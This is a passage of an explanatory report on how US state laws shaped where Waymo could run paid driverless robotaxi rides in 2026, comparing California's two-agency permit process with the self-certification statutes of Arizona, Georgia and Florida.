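# State regulation and Waymo's robotaxi service in 2026

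## Where did Waymo carry paying riders in March 2026, and who decides where it may?

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which are driverless cars that passengers hail by app. In March 2026 it announced that it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US metropolitan areas. There is no national licence for robotaxis, so a company that wants to charge fares for driverless rides has to satisfy the law of each state it enters, and those laws differ widely. In spring 2026 California required permits, Florida let a company start once it met the conditions in a statute, and New York still required a licensed driver in the vehicle.

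### The footprint in March 2026

The ten metropolitan areas lay in five states.

| State | Metropolitan areas | First public riders |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Phoenix | before 2025 |
| California | San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles | before 2025 |
| Georgia | Atlanta | 2025 |
| Texas | Austin | 2025 |
| Texas | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | February 2026 |
| Florida | Miami | early 2026 |
| Florida | Orlando | February 2026 |

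Some accounts name only three states, which is too few. Others are out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*, a July 2025 briefing for Congress, named only Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas because Waymo had not yet opened in Florida.

Most of Waymo's service areas in March 2026 were new. The company began 2025 with commercial service in three cities, according to Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. By February 2026 it served six metropolitan areas, and on 24 February it admitted its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) describes this as the company's first opening in several cities at once.

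Waymo's weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. These are the company's own figures; *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh) traces the latest to a Waymo post on X. The four cities that opened in February probably supplied less than a fifth of the March rides. According to CultureMap San Antonio's *San Antonio riders can now hail self-driving Waymo robotaxis*, the six older areas already accounted for more than 400,000 trips a week when the new ones opened, and the new ones started with invited riders only. Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing its service to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

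### The stages of a launch

News that Waymo is "coming" to a city can mean anything from an employee driving a car fitted with cameras to a service that any visitor can use. The company goes through much the same stages in every city.

Waymo starts with human drivers when it enters a new city. When it arrived in Minneapolis in November 2025, a spokesperson told Axios that employees would first map the city by driving cars fitted with sensors (*Waymo debuts in Minneapolis*, 2025). The cars would then drive themselves with a trained specialist in the driver's seat, who would leave only once Waymo had validated the system on local streets. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) outlines how the company does this by comparing the system's driving in the new city with a proven baseline, looking for local peculiarities, and refining the software where they cause trouble.

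The next stage is driverless testing, in which nobody sits at the wheel and the public cannot ride. Waymo reached this stage in Miami in November 2025 and planned to start in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in the following weeks. Any passengers tend to be staff. Fortune (2024) reported that Waymo and Google employees were taking rides in Austin in August 2024. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) post of 8 July announced the same arrangement for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa.

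Waymo then admits the public in two steps, first by invitation and then to anyone with the app. In February 2026 it picked riders from the tens of thousands of people in the four new cities who had downloaded its app, and it added more on a rolling basis. The fleets were small at first, with dozens of cars in Houston, according to KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026). Dallas stayed invitation-only until 4 August 2026, roughly eight months after the first empty cars ran there. By then Waymo had carried nearly 150,000 people from its Dallas interest list. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Waymo chose Denver in autumn 2025 and warned of a long period with humans in the driver's seat. The first members of the public rode there about a year later, in September 2026.

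Of these transitions, state law mainly affects taking the human out of the driver's seat and charging the first fare. An employee driving a mapping car is legally an ordinary motorist, so Waymo can map a city even in a state that has no legal way to run a robotaxi service. In March 2026 its website listed 21 cities as "Up Next", including New York and Chicago, but being listed didn't mean Waymo had legal permission to open there.

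Level 4 automation makes it technically possible to remove the driver. The engineering body SAE International grades automation from 0 to 5, and regulators have adopted its scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) explains that at Level 3, a person must take over when the system reaches its limits. A Level 4 system can drive and bring the car to a safe stop without human help, but only within set limits. Level 5 would have no such limits, and nobody sells it. *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026), a survey for the Connecticut legislature, uses Waymo as its example of Level 4.

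Engineers call those limits the operational design domain. It covers the places, roads, speeds and conditions for which the company designed the system, or in which a regulator lets it drive. The domain can be much smaller than the city. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported on 4 August, the day Dallas opened to everyone, that public riders there could not yet use the freeways. Driverless freeway tests were due to begin soon, and tests at the terminals of Love Field airport were still under way.

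### Federal, state and local powers

In American law, the federal government has long regulated the vehicle, while the states regulate the driver and most of what happens on the road. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, proposed keeping that split largely unchanged for automated cars. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* lists the duties of each level of government and urges states to leave the safety design and performance of the driving system to the federal government. Judging by *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*, in the AASHTO Journal published by their national association, state transport officials broadly accept the division but want states and localities to remain the primary authorities on the rules of the road.

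At the federal level, NHTSA writes safety standards for equipment such as brakes, mirrors, seat belts and steering columns, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply before selling them. No federal standard yet measures how well an automated system drives. Most Level 4 cars have kept a steering wheel and pedals, so they have met standards written for human drivers. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, designed a less conventional vehicle and needed an exemption. NHTSA granted it on 30 July 2026, for 2,500 vehicles over two years, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

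NHTSA has more power once the cars are on the road. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. It can open a defect investigation, which generally takes between 4 and 18 months, and it can require a recall. For an automated car, the remedy may be an over-the-air software update. None of these powers lets NHTSA authorize a taxi service in a particular city. Congress could create a national framework, but the Eno Center for Transportation reported that it had not done so as of August 2026. The bill that would have created one for passenger cars had not made it into the House's main transport package.

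States license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, regulate insurance and liability, and decide who may carry passengers for hire. These powers all predate robotaxis, and any of them can keep a robotaxi off the road. NHTSA gives the example of a rule requiring drivers to keep one hand on the steering wheel, which would block a driverless car without mentioning automation.

Insurance requirements differ widely between states. Smith lists a minimum of $5 million in liability coverage for a Level 4 car in California and $1 million for one in a Florida ride-hailing network. Texas requires the same coverage as for any other car: $30,000 for one injured person, $60,000 in total for everyone injured in a crash, and $25,000 for property damage.

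Cities and counties have the powers their state leaves them. According to a survey of state laws that Law360 published in late 2024, Pennsylvania requires an operator to give a municipality ten days' notice before starting there, while Illinois forbids local governments to ban autonomous vehicles. The Illinois rule is an example of preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules on a matter.

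### Three kinds of state law

Before Waymo can carry paying passengers in driverless cars in California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the driverless operation and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) must approve the paid service. In San Diego, Waymo announced driverless rides for its employees in July 2026. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the CPUC approved service in San Diego and Sacramento in mid-August. Waymo opened the San Diego service to the public on 2 September.

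Florida law lets a company start operating without a special permit once it self-certifies that its cars meet the law's conditions. Law360 found the same three conditions in most of the permissive statutes, including Florida's: the car can obey traffic law, it can reach a safe state if the system fails, and it carries the manufacturer's label certifying that it met federal safety standards.

New York is closed to robotaxi services. *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a table of state laws kept by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), lists the state as "testing only", with a licensed driver in the vehicle. Ohio, Maine and Washington also allow only testing but do not require the driver to be in the car, so a company could test there with nobody at the wheel and still have no right to launch a service.

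Some states have no law on robotaxis, which makes it harder to tell what is allowed there than in a state with a ban. Minnesota's transport department told Axios only that the state had no specific legislation and that operations on public roads had to comply with existing law. This differed from what the department had told Axios before.

The number of states in each group varies by source. Two tables from July 2026 cover all 50 states, but neither was made to answer this exact question. The last column below combines them and counts only laws that could cover a passenger robotaxi.

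| Kind of state law | Smith | IIHS | Combined, for a passenger robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit before service | 2 | 28, including states with no special permit | at least 5 |
| Permission by statute | 23 | counted in the 28 above | at most 21 |
| Testing only | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| No rule that applies | 12 | 14 | 16 |

Smith surveyed insurance rules and also noted whether the type of operation was "full operation", "operation following approval" or testing. The 12 states in the bottom row are those without an insurance rule for autonomous vehicles, though one of them, Montana, permits the cars to operate. IIHS separates deployment from testing but does not show which deployment states require a permit first. The two tables differ on seven states. Smith lists Connecticut, Illinois, Minnesota and Oregon as testing states, while IIHS lists nothing for them. Only the IIHS table lists Michigan,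 Montana and Virginia under deployment.

Several entries need correcting before the numbers are useful for robotaxis. Louisiana's law covers only commercial motor vehicles, and Virginia's is a pilot for trucks that protect road works, so neither belongs in the 28. Smith still listed Texas under "full operation", but Baker Donelson's *Autonomous Vehicle Statutes and Regulations* (2026) records that commercial driverless operators there have needed state authorization since 28 May 2026. That puts Texas in the permit group with California and Arkansas. New Hampshire and Pennsylvania probably belong there too, since Law360's survey lists both as requiring approval. That survey is dated and wrongly lists California as a testing-only state, so "at least 5" is a cautious minimum.

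The total of 26 open states is better supported, because MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* gives the same number for April 2026. In the other 24 states, and in Washington, D.C., which allows only testing, companies had no clear legal way to run a paid driverless service.

In March 2026, Waymo carried paying riders in five of the roughly 26 states that allowed it. California was the only one of the five that required a special driverless permit, because the Texas rule had not yet taken effect. Eight of the ten metropolitan areas Waymo served were in the other four states. About 20 more states also allowed the service but had none, so permissive law does not fully explain where Waymo operated.

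## What did California require before Waymo could charge for a driverless ride?

Waymo needed approval from two California agencies, the DMV and the CPUC. A company must hold a DMV deployment permit before it can apply to the CPUC to offer paid driverless service.

The DMV and the CPUC both issue permits in stages. The DMV's rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014, and its rules for driverless testing and public use followed on 2 April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The CPUC created two pilot programmes for free rides in 2018. In late 2020 it added two programmes that allow fares.

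| Agency | Permit | Person in the driver's seat | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV | Drivered testing | Yes | No |
| DMV | Driverless testing | No | No |
| DMV | Deployment | Depends on the vehicle | Only with CPUC permission |
| CPUC | Drivered pilot | Yes | No |
| CPUC | Driverless pilot | No | No |
| CPUC | Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes |
| CPUC | Driverless deployment | No | Yes |

In mid-2023 Waymo held three of the four CPUC permits, according to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023). It could charge for rides in San Francisco with a safety driver in the car and give free driverless rides there, but it could not yet charge for a driverless ride.

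### The DMV's three permits

The DMV adopted a new version of its rules on 28 April 2026. Waymo's earlier approvals, including the large one of November 2025, came under older versions, which had the same three permits. This section describes the current conditions.

To test with a driver, a company applies under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. The $3,600 fee covers up to ten cars and 20 test drivers. The company lists every car by its identification number and software version. It can meet the state's $5 million liability requirement with an insurance policy, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance. Before testing on public roads, it must test the cars in controlled conditions that resemble those roads. Test drivers must have held a valid licence for three years and have no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. Members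 of the public may ride along if nobody pays.

The application also includes a safety case, which the DMV defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the automated system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. It covers the driving system, cybersecurity, maintenance, the staff who assist the cars remotely, and the company's response to incidents. The company writes the safety case and does the testing that supports it, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to review it.

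To get a driverless testing permit, a company must first drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a safety driver, spread throughout the operational design domain (the places and conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself). It must report those miles to the DMV, along with system failures, hard braking and any crashes it reported to NHTSA. It must also certify that the car meets the definition of Level 4 or 5 automation and has a communication link to remote staff, and publish a plan telling police and firefighters how to approach the car, switch off its automated mode and tow it. Since July 2026, applicants have also had to certify that remote staff will answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and that the company will order its fleet out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request.

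Before deployment, a company must drive another 50,000 miles on its driverless testing permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the requirement as 50,000 miles at each phase for light vehicles, so a new robotaxi company needs at least 100,000 miles in all. Heavy vehicles need ten times as many, a total that Cannon (2026) puts at a million miles in *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

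The mileage requirement is fairly easy for a large company to meet. Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish a phase in ten days. Spreading the miles across the whole intended territory and assembling the safety case probably take longer.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the rest of the deployment application. The fee is $3,275, and the company again needs insurance, a bond or self-insurance. The company must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the approved domain and that they record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. It must also report every immobilization in the past 12 months, which is when a driverless car stopped in a traffic lane and a person had to retrieve it or drive it away.

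The DMV has 30 business days to tell the company whether its application is complete. It must approve a complete application if it is satisfied, based on the company's testing, that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The previous rules, as the CPUC described them in 2024, required the DMV to be satisfied that the cars were "safe to operate on public roads".

A deployment permit does not expire, but it covers only what the company applied for. Waymo must apply for an amendment before it enters a new area, uses a new type of road, adds a vehicle model, changes its operating hours or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. An amendment requires an updated safety case, the same fee and 25,000 test miles.

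Cities have little say at this stage. The company must send local authorities written notice of the roads, dates and hours of operation, and the DMV must give public notice at least 30 days before it approves a driverless application. If the DMV refuses a permit, the company can demand a hearing, but the deployment rules contain no equivalent procedure for a city or resident that objects to an approval.

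Once the service is running, the company reports its crashes on NHTSA's timetable and files quarterly figures for miles driven, immobilizations and system failures. According to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, the system-failure reports replace annual counts of "disengagements", times when a car left autonomous mode during testing. The 2026 rules also created notices of noncompliance for traffic violations and let the DMV restrict permits in more specific ways.

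### The CPUC's passenger permits

None of this changed the requirements of the second agency, the CPUC, as the law firm Covington noted in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The CPUC regulates Waymo as a charter-party carrier, a legal category for prearranged passenger transport. To charge for driverless rides, a company needs a carrier permit, a DMV deployment permit and insurance for its cars. It must attest that at least one car representative of its fleet has operated on California roads for 30 days or more since the DMV issued the deployment permit. It must also file a map of the domain the DMV approved and explain how passengers will learn that the car has no driver and agree to ride in it.

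The main document is the Passenger Safety Plan, in which the company explains how it will help riders find the right car and get in and out safely, how they can reach staff during the trip, and what happens if someone inside or outside the car becomes hostile. The company must show that these measures also work for passengers with disabilities, and describe how it handles complaints. If it wants strangers to share a car, it must add measures against assault and harassment. Waymo did not propose shared rides in its first application.

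CPUC staff check whether the application is complete and whether the plan is reasonable for the proposed service. The CPUC has never set a maximum crash rate for them to apply. In 2020, it chose to collect data first and consider targets when the industry was more mature. Permit holders file quarterly reports that include trip data.

A company applies through an "advice letter", the CPUC's standard form of written request. The commissioners vote on a company's first application for paid driverless service. If the company later makes a change that materially affects its Passenger Safety Plan, it files a revised plan, which staff can approve without a vote. Staff decide "as a technical matter" whether the change falls within what the commissioners have already authorized.

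Anyone may protest within 20 days, but only on narrow grounds. A protester can argue that the company gave improper notice, that the filing contains material errors, that approval would break a law or a CPUC order, or that the matter needs a formal hearing. A protester can also argue that the request is unjust or unreasonable, unless that would reopen something the CPUC has already decided. Objections to the policy itself do not count. If staff approve a filing over a protest, the protester can ask the commissioners to review the decision, but the approval stays in force during the review.

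If the DMV suspends or revokes a company's permit after launch, the company's CPUC permission to carry passengers in driverless deployment lapses automatically.

### Waymo's first three filings

Waymo applied for paid driverless service on 12 December 2022. The DMV had already approved it to operate in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, at all hours, in rain and fog, and on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour.

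San Francisco's transport agencies and its disability office protested. They wanted the CPUC to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in set steps. They had documented driverless cars blocking traffic. Most of those cars were not Waymo's, but the city said it lacked the data to tell whether that was because Waymo drove better or because it drove less. The Los Angeles transport department and the California Transit Association raised similar concerns. Thirty-eight organizations and individuals, including disability groups, chambers of commerce and legislators, wrote in support.

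The two sides also disagreed about safety. The CPUC cited federal crash reports showing that Waymo's driverless cars had been in no injury collisions in California. San Francisco replied that the same data contained at least four. The CPUC answered that a safety driver had been present in all four, and that in three a human driver had hit the Waymo from behind. The city also calculated that Waymo appeared to have a higher rate of injury collisions than average human drivers, but the CPUC rejected this analysis as not rigorous enough.

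The commissioners approved the application on 10 August 2023. They called unplanned stops and poor interactions with first responders "concerning", but declined to limit the territory, the hours or the number of cars. They reasoned that the DMV has authority over whether a vehicle can operate safely on the road, so the CPUC would not alter operating conditions that the DMV had approved. San Francisco asked for a rehearing the following month.

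The next filing covered parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula. The DMV approved the territory on 11 January 2024, Waymo filed a revised Passenger Safety Plan eight days later, and CPUC staff approved it on 1 March. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024) lists 81 supportive responses and five protests:

- The City of South San Francisco took no position on the expansion itself, but said the process gave the public too little notice and no chance to submit evidence.
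- San Mateo County said Waymo had not consulted it. It later clarified that company representatives had met three county supervisors and the county executive.
- The Los Angeles transport department wanted more data and more local oversight. It considered the expansion premature while the state legislature was debating a bill to give cities more control.
- The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wanted a formal vote by the commissioners, and argued that state law required an environmental review.
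- The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance argued that the CPUC relied too heavily on the DMV for vehicle safety and that Waymo's plan neglected first responders.

Staff found that none of these were valid grounds for protest. They wrote that the only question before them was whether the revised plan met the 2020 requirements. They also refused requests for an evidentiary hearing because no protester had identified a disputed fact that a hearing could settle. Several protesters asked the commissioners to review the approval, and the commissioners upheld it on 20 June 2024.

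The third filing added San José and more of the Peninsula, and CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025) approved it on 19 May 2025.

| Territory | DMV approval | Filed with CPUC | CPUC approval | Days at CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, part of San Mateo County | before filing | 12 Dec 2022 | 10 Aug 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the Peninsula | 11 Jan 2024 | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | 42 |
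| San José, more of the Peninsula | 17 Mar 2025 | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Sacramento, San Diego and other areas | 21 Nov 2025 | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 198 |

### The expansion to Sacramento and San Diego

The fourth filing was by far the largest. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved additional parts of Northern and Southern California and a new vehicle, the Ojai, but Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in the new areas until 14 August 2026, almost nine months later. The approval covers 18 counties, from Sonoma and Sacramento in the north to San Diego in the south, which Engadget lists in *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). Twelve of them were new to Waymo's paid service. The approved domain included freeways until the DMV banned Waymo from them in November 2026, as Kelety reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles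 from state freeways* (2026).

Waymo was responsible for part of the nine months, since it took 68 days to file, compared with eight or nine days for the two previous expansions. According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff asked for more information on 1 May, 93 days after Waymo filed. Waymo answered in two weeks, and approval came 91 days after that.

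Staff examined the updated Passenger Safety Plan, which described how the company's safety measures would work in the Ojai. The plan also described several new features that let riders sound the horn to find their car, adjust the pickup point as the car approached, and press an on-screen prompt for urgent help. Support staff could now send a replacement car if a trip broke down.

The questions of 1 May concerned children riding alone and the safety of riders during major disruptions. On children, Waymo described its age requirements for opening an account (at least 18 in California), how it detects an unaccompanied minor in the car, and what it does next. On disruptions, Waymo told staff about its incident response teams, how it changes operations in an emergency, and how it keeps riders informed. A widespread power cut in San Francisco had caused Waymo cars to stop on 20 December 2025, an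 incident that its competitor Tesla (2026) also raised in comments to the CPUC.

San Diego's public transport agency, the Metropolitan Transit System, had cited the same power cut in its protest, fearing that stalled cars would block buses and trolley tracks. It also argued that Waymo would damage the taxi trade, which the agency regulates, and that cities should have a say in whether robotaxis operate there. Its taxi advisory committee filed a second protest about jobs and small businesses. CPUC staff rejected both protests. They referred road safety to the DMV and treated local control and competition as policy matters for a separate proceeding. When the CPUC opened a shorter protest period on Waymo's additional answers, nobody protested.

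It is hard to tell from the public record why the review took so long. The approval letter lists no steps between Waymo's reply to the protests on 24 February and the staff questions more than nine weeks later. The CPUC had extended its deadline, first to 27 June and then, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026), to 25 September. Such extensions are common, and CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* states that the date is only the maximum time allowed. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of the expansion, describes the decision as fairly fast for California's bureaucracy.

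The delay to riders was probably much shorter than nine months, because Waymo was still preparing its service. When the DMV approved the territory, Waymo expected to open in San Diego in mid-2026, according to Digital Watch's *Waymo wins regulatory green light to expand robotaxi reach*. San Diego then went from employee rides to public service on the same schedule as Tampa, where Waymo needed no equivalent of the CPUC permit. The permit may still have caused some delay, because Waymo may have timed its San Diego tests around the expected approval. Sacramento received permission on the same day as San Diego but did not open in September, so something other than the permit was delaying it by then.

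### Whether California needs both approvals

Much of the paperwork overlaps. Both agencies require insurance, a map of where the cars will operate, a way for passengers to talk to staff, and plans for emergencies. When Waymo expands, the CPUC accepts the territory the DMV has approved and reviews an update to a plan it has already approved for other parts of the state. The CPUC's February 2026 list of driverless deployment filings contains four from Waymo and two from Cruise, a rival robotaxi company. The CPUC approved all six, although it later stayed one of Cruise's approvals. This record could mean the CPUC's review adds little, or that companies apply only when they are ready.

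The argument for a second approval is that a car can drive well and still be unsafe for its passenger. A child may be travelling alone, or a blind passenger may be unable to find the door. The DMV's safety case touches on misuse by passengers, but it mainly covers the driving system and the company's operations on the road. The CPUC's question about unaccompanied children is the clearest example of something the DMV's review could easily miss. Its question about power cuts overlaps more with the DMV's work, because the DMV also collects data on stalled cars and requires emergency plans.

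The CPUC process is also more open to outsiders. The agency publishes applications and protests, and must explain in writing why it rejected an objection. So far, objections have not changed the territory, hours or fleet size in any of Waymo's four approvals.

Oversight by two agencies still leaves gaps. A stalled robotaxi that delays a trolley may injure nobody, so it is not clearly covered by a DMV test based on accidents, deaths and injuries. The CPUC regards the car's behaviour on the road as the DMV's responsibility. Yet in 2023 the CPUC's commissioners wrote of public and passenger safety that "we cannot have one without the other", which makes their narrow reviews of later expansions harder to defend. Judging by the four filings, the CPUC's review of a company's first application has a clear purpose of its own, but its reviews of new territory mostly confirm that a familiar plan is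 still complete. The 2026 review took more than three times as long as either of the previous two expansion reviews.

The CPUC could change this through a rulemaking it opened in August 2025, to which staff referred San Diego's objections. At the CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026) in January, Commissioner Baker said the purpose of the rulemaking was to refine the rules for autonomous passenger service. Tesla submitted comments in February, as did San Francisco's transport agency in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The CPUC issued a first proposed decision, Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), on 4 September, three weeks after approving Waymo's expansion under the existing rules.

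## Why did Arizona, Georgia and Florida need no comparable permit?

Arizona, Georgia and Florida each wrote their conditions for driverless cars into law and let the company declare that it meets them. No official in these states has to judge the driving system before the public can ride. Arizona came closest to California's model, because Waymo needed a state permit to charge fares there. Waymo received that permit, the same one Uber and Lyft held for cars with human drivers, in 12 days.

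### Arizona's executive orders

In August 2015, before Arizona had a statute on self-driving cars, Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order telling state agencies to support them on public roads. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's summary, *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, a licensed employee, contractor or other authorized person had to monitor the car. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates major transport crashes, later explained that this person could be inside or outside the car and only had to direct its movement if necessary. The order did not instruct the transport department to require applications.

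When Uber moved test cars to Arizona in December 2016, the Arizona Department of Transportation, in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), advertised that the state required no special permits or licences as part of its appeal.

Ducey's second order, of 1 March 2018, set terms for cars with nobody inside. A company had to state in writing that its cars met federal safety standards or had an exemption, that they satisfied the state's registration, licensing and insurance rules, and that they could reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a complete stop, if the driving system failed. The Arizona Daily Star reported that police could cite the operator for a traffic offence even if it was a corporation.

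The statement was due within 60 days of the start of testing, so a company could put empty cars on the road before filing it. The NTSB pointed out that the transport department had no process for checking whether a statement was accurate. Companies that tested with a person in the car did not have to file anything.

### Arizona's 2021 statute

In 2021 the legislature turned much of the second order into law. The bill passed the House 59–0 and the Senate 26–1, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*. Its new sections began at 28-9601 in the bill but are now 28-9701 to 28-9708 in the state code.

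The main requirements are in the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*. Before a company runs a car without a human driver, it must submit a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement. The plan goes to the transport department and the Department of Public Safety. It tells police and other emergency crews how to handle the car in an emergency or a traffic stop, and whom to contact about insurance and tickets. In the written statement, which goes to the transport department, the company acknowledges that:

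- the car complies with federal safety standards and carries the required labels, or has a federal exemption;
- the car will reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails;
- the car can obey traffic law, and whoever submits the statement may receive the ticket if it does not;
- the car meets the state's title, registration, licensing and insurance requirements.

The Arizona Department of Transportation's web page for operators, *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*, lists only the same two documents. The statute does not give the department a role in approving or refusing them, and it does not require a minimum test mileage or a safety case. If a company fails to file, the department can order its cars off the road immediately, but only until the documents arrive.

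The statute treats the automated system as the driver while it is engaged, but tickets for its driving go to whoever signed the statement. The system needs no driving licence, and the law treats it as performing electronically any physical act that a driver must perform. Passengers still have some duties. For example, police can cite a parent or accompanying adult if a child under 16 rides without a seat belt.

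According to Smith, Arizona requires the same minimum insurance for a robotaxi as for any other car: $25,000 for one injured person, $50,000 for everyone injured in a crash, and $15,000 for property damage. California's $5 million minimum is 100 times Arizona's $50,000.

Arizona does not require regular reports of miles driven, stalled cars or system failures. After a crash that injures someone, the car must stop and stay near the scene until the car or its owner has contacted the police and the injured person has the owner's name, address and registration number. NHTSA's national crash reporting rules also apply.

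The Arizona Legislature also limited what officials could add later. Under its 2021 act, only the transport and public safety departments may enforce the law, and neither may impose "unreasonable or unduly burdensome" rules. Cities and counties may not add requirements, although airports can charge fees and choose where the cars wait.

### The Arizona permit to charge fares

Arizona, like California, regulates driverless operation and charging for rides separately. To charge riders, Waymo needed a permit as a transportation network company, the legal category for ride-hailing apps. Digital Trends reported that Waymo applied on 12 January 2018 and received the permit on 24 January. A spokesman for the transport department confirmed that the permit let Waymo's driverless minivans carry paying riders, according to TechCentral's *First driverless taxis to hit the US* (2018). Ratchet+Wrench (2018),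 a trade magazine for repair shops, reported that the permit did not distinguish between human-driven and autonomous cars.

The 2021 act kept this arrangement. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9704. On-demand autonomous vehicle networks*, a driverless network may operate under the ride-hailing law, except for provisions that by their nature apply only to a human driver. This exception leaves few requirements. An Arizona Legislature summary of the ride-hailing law lists four things a company must do before a driver can accept trips. Three concern the driver: an application, a criminal background check and a review of the driving record. The fourth requires the car to meet the safety and emissions standards for private vehicles and have its brakes and tyres inspected at least once a year. None of the four resembles the Passenger Safety Plan that the CPUC reviews in California.

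### Georgia and Florida

Georgia's 2017 act, Senate Bill 219, allows a fully autonomous car to run with nobody in it if the car is registered and insured, can obey traffic law, met federal safety standards when it was built, and can reach a minimal risk condition after a failure. Unlike Arizona, Georgia defines the operator as the person who causes the car to move with its automated system engaged. For a robotaxi, that is most naturally the company, although the definition could be read to cover a passenger who presses a start button.

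Florida's 2019 act, House Bill 311, removed the need for a licensed human operator. It treats the automated system as the operator whenever it is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the car. Software cannot pay a fine, but the act does not specify which person or company should receive a ticket. Arizona settles that question through its written statement. Florida, like Arizona, places driverless networks under its ride-hailing law, without the parts that make sense only for human drivers.

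Georgia and Florida both require more insurance than Arizona. Georgia applies its minimums for limousines, according to Smith. Florida requires $1 million in liability cover and $10,000 of personal injury protection, which covers medical costs regardless of fault.

| | Arizona | Georgia | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | 2021 act, after orders of 2015 and 2018 | 2017 act | 2019 act |
| Who counts as the driver | The automated system | Whoever causes the car to move | The automated system |
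| Who gets a traffic ticket | Whoever filed the written statement | The operator, most naturally the company | The act names nobody |
| Minimum cover for one injured person | $25,000 | $100,000 | $1 million in total for a crash |
| Minimum cover for all injuries in a crash | $50,000 | $300,000 | Included in the $1 million |
| Minimum cover for property damage | $15,000 | $50,000 | Included in the $1 million |
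| What the company reports | Statement and police plan before launch, crashes to the police | Crashes to the police | Crashes to the police |
| Official approval of the driving system | None | None | None |

None of the three had added an approval step by July 2026, when Smith still listed them all under "full operation".

### From announcement to public service

Waymo spent far longer preparing its service in these states than waiting for officials.

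| Area | Announcement or first trial | First cars with nobody at the wheel | First public riders | Wait for a state permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | April 2017 | November 2017 | December 2018 with safety drivers, October 2020 without | 12 days |
| Atlanta | September 2024 | Before June 2025 | June 2025 | None |
| Miami | December 2024 | November 2025 | January 2026 | None |
| Orlando | By November 2025 | Planned for late 2025 | February 2026 | None |

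In Phoenix, Waymo gave selected residents free rides from April 2017, at first with engineers at the wheel. By November it was sending out cars with nobody in the driver's seat, four months before Ducey's second order set terms for doing so. The permit of January 2018 removed the last legal obstacle to charging fares, but Waymo waited more than ten months to start its paid service and kept safety drivers in most of the cars. It did not open driverless rides to the general public until October 2020.

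The later launches were quicker. Waymo and Uber announced their Atlanta service in September 2024, and riders could hail the cars through Uber's app nine months later. Miami took about 13 months, most of them before Waymo removed the safety driver. Orlando had its first public riders about three months after Waymo said driverless testing would soon begin there. Waymo needed no state decision to move from one stage to the next, so these gaps reflect mapping, validation and the supply of cars.

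The laws had been in force for years. Georgia's was seven years old when Waymo announced its Atlanta service, and Florida's was five when it announced its Miami service. A company with a good enough car could have launched at any point in between.

It is hard to say how much time the lack of a permit saved. The Miami launch took longer than the nine months between California's two approvals for San Diego. The advantage is clearer after launch. Arizona's written statement is not tied to a territory, so Waymo can extend its Phoenix service without a new approval. California requires a permit amendment for the same change.

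### Arizona's response to the Tempe crash

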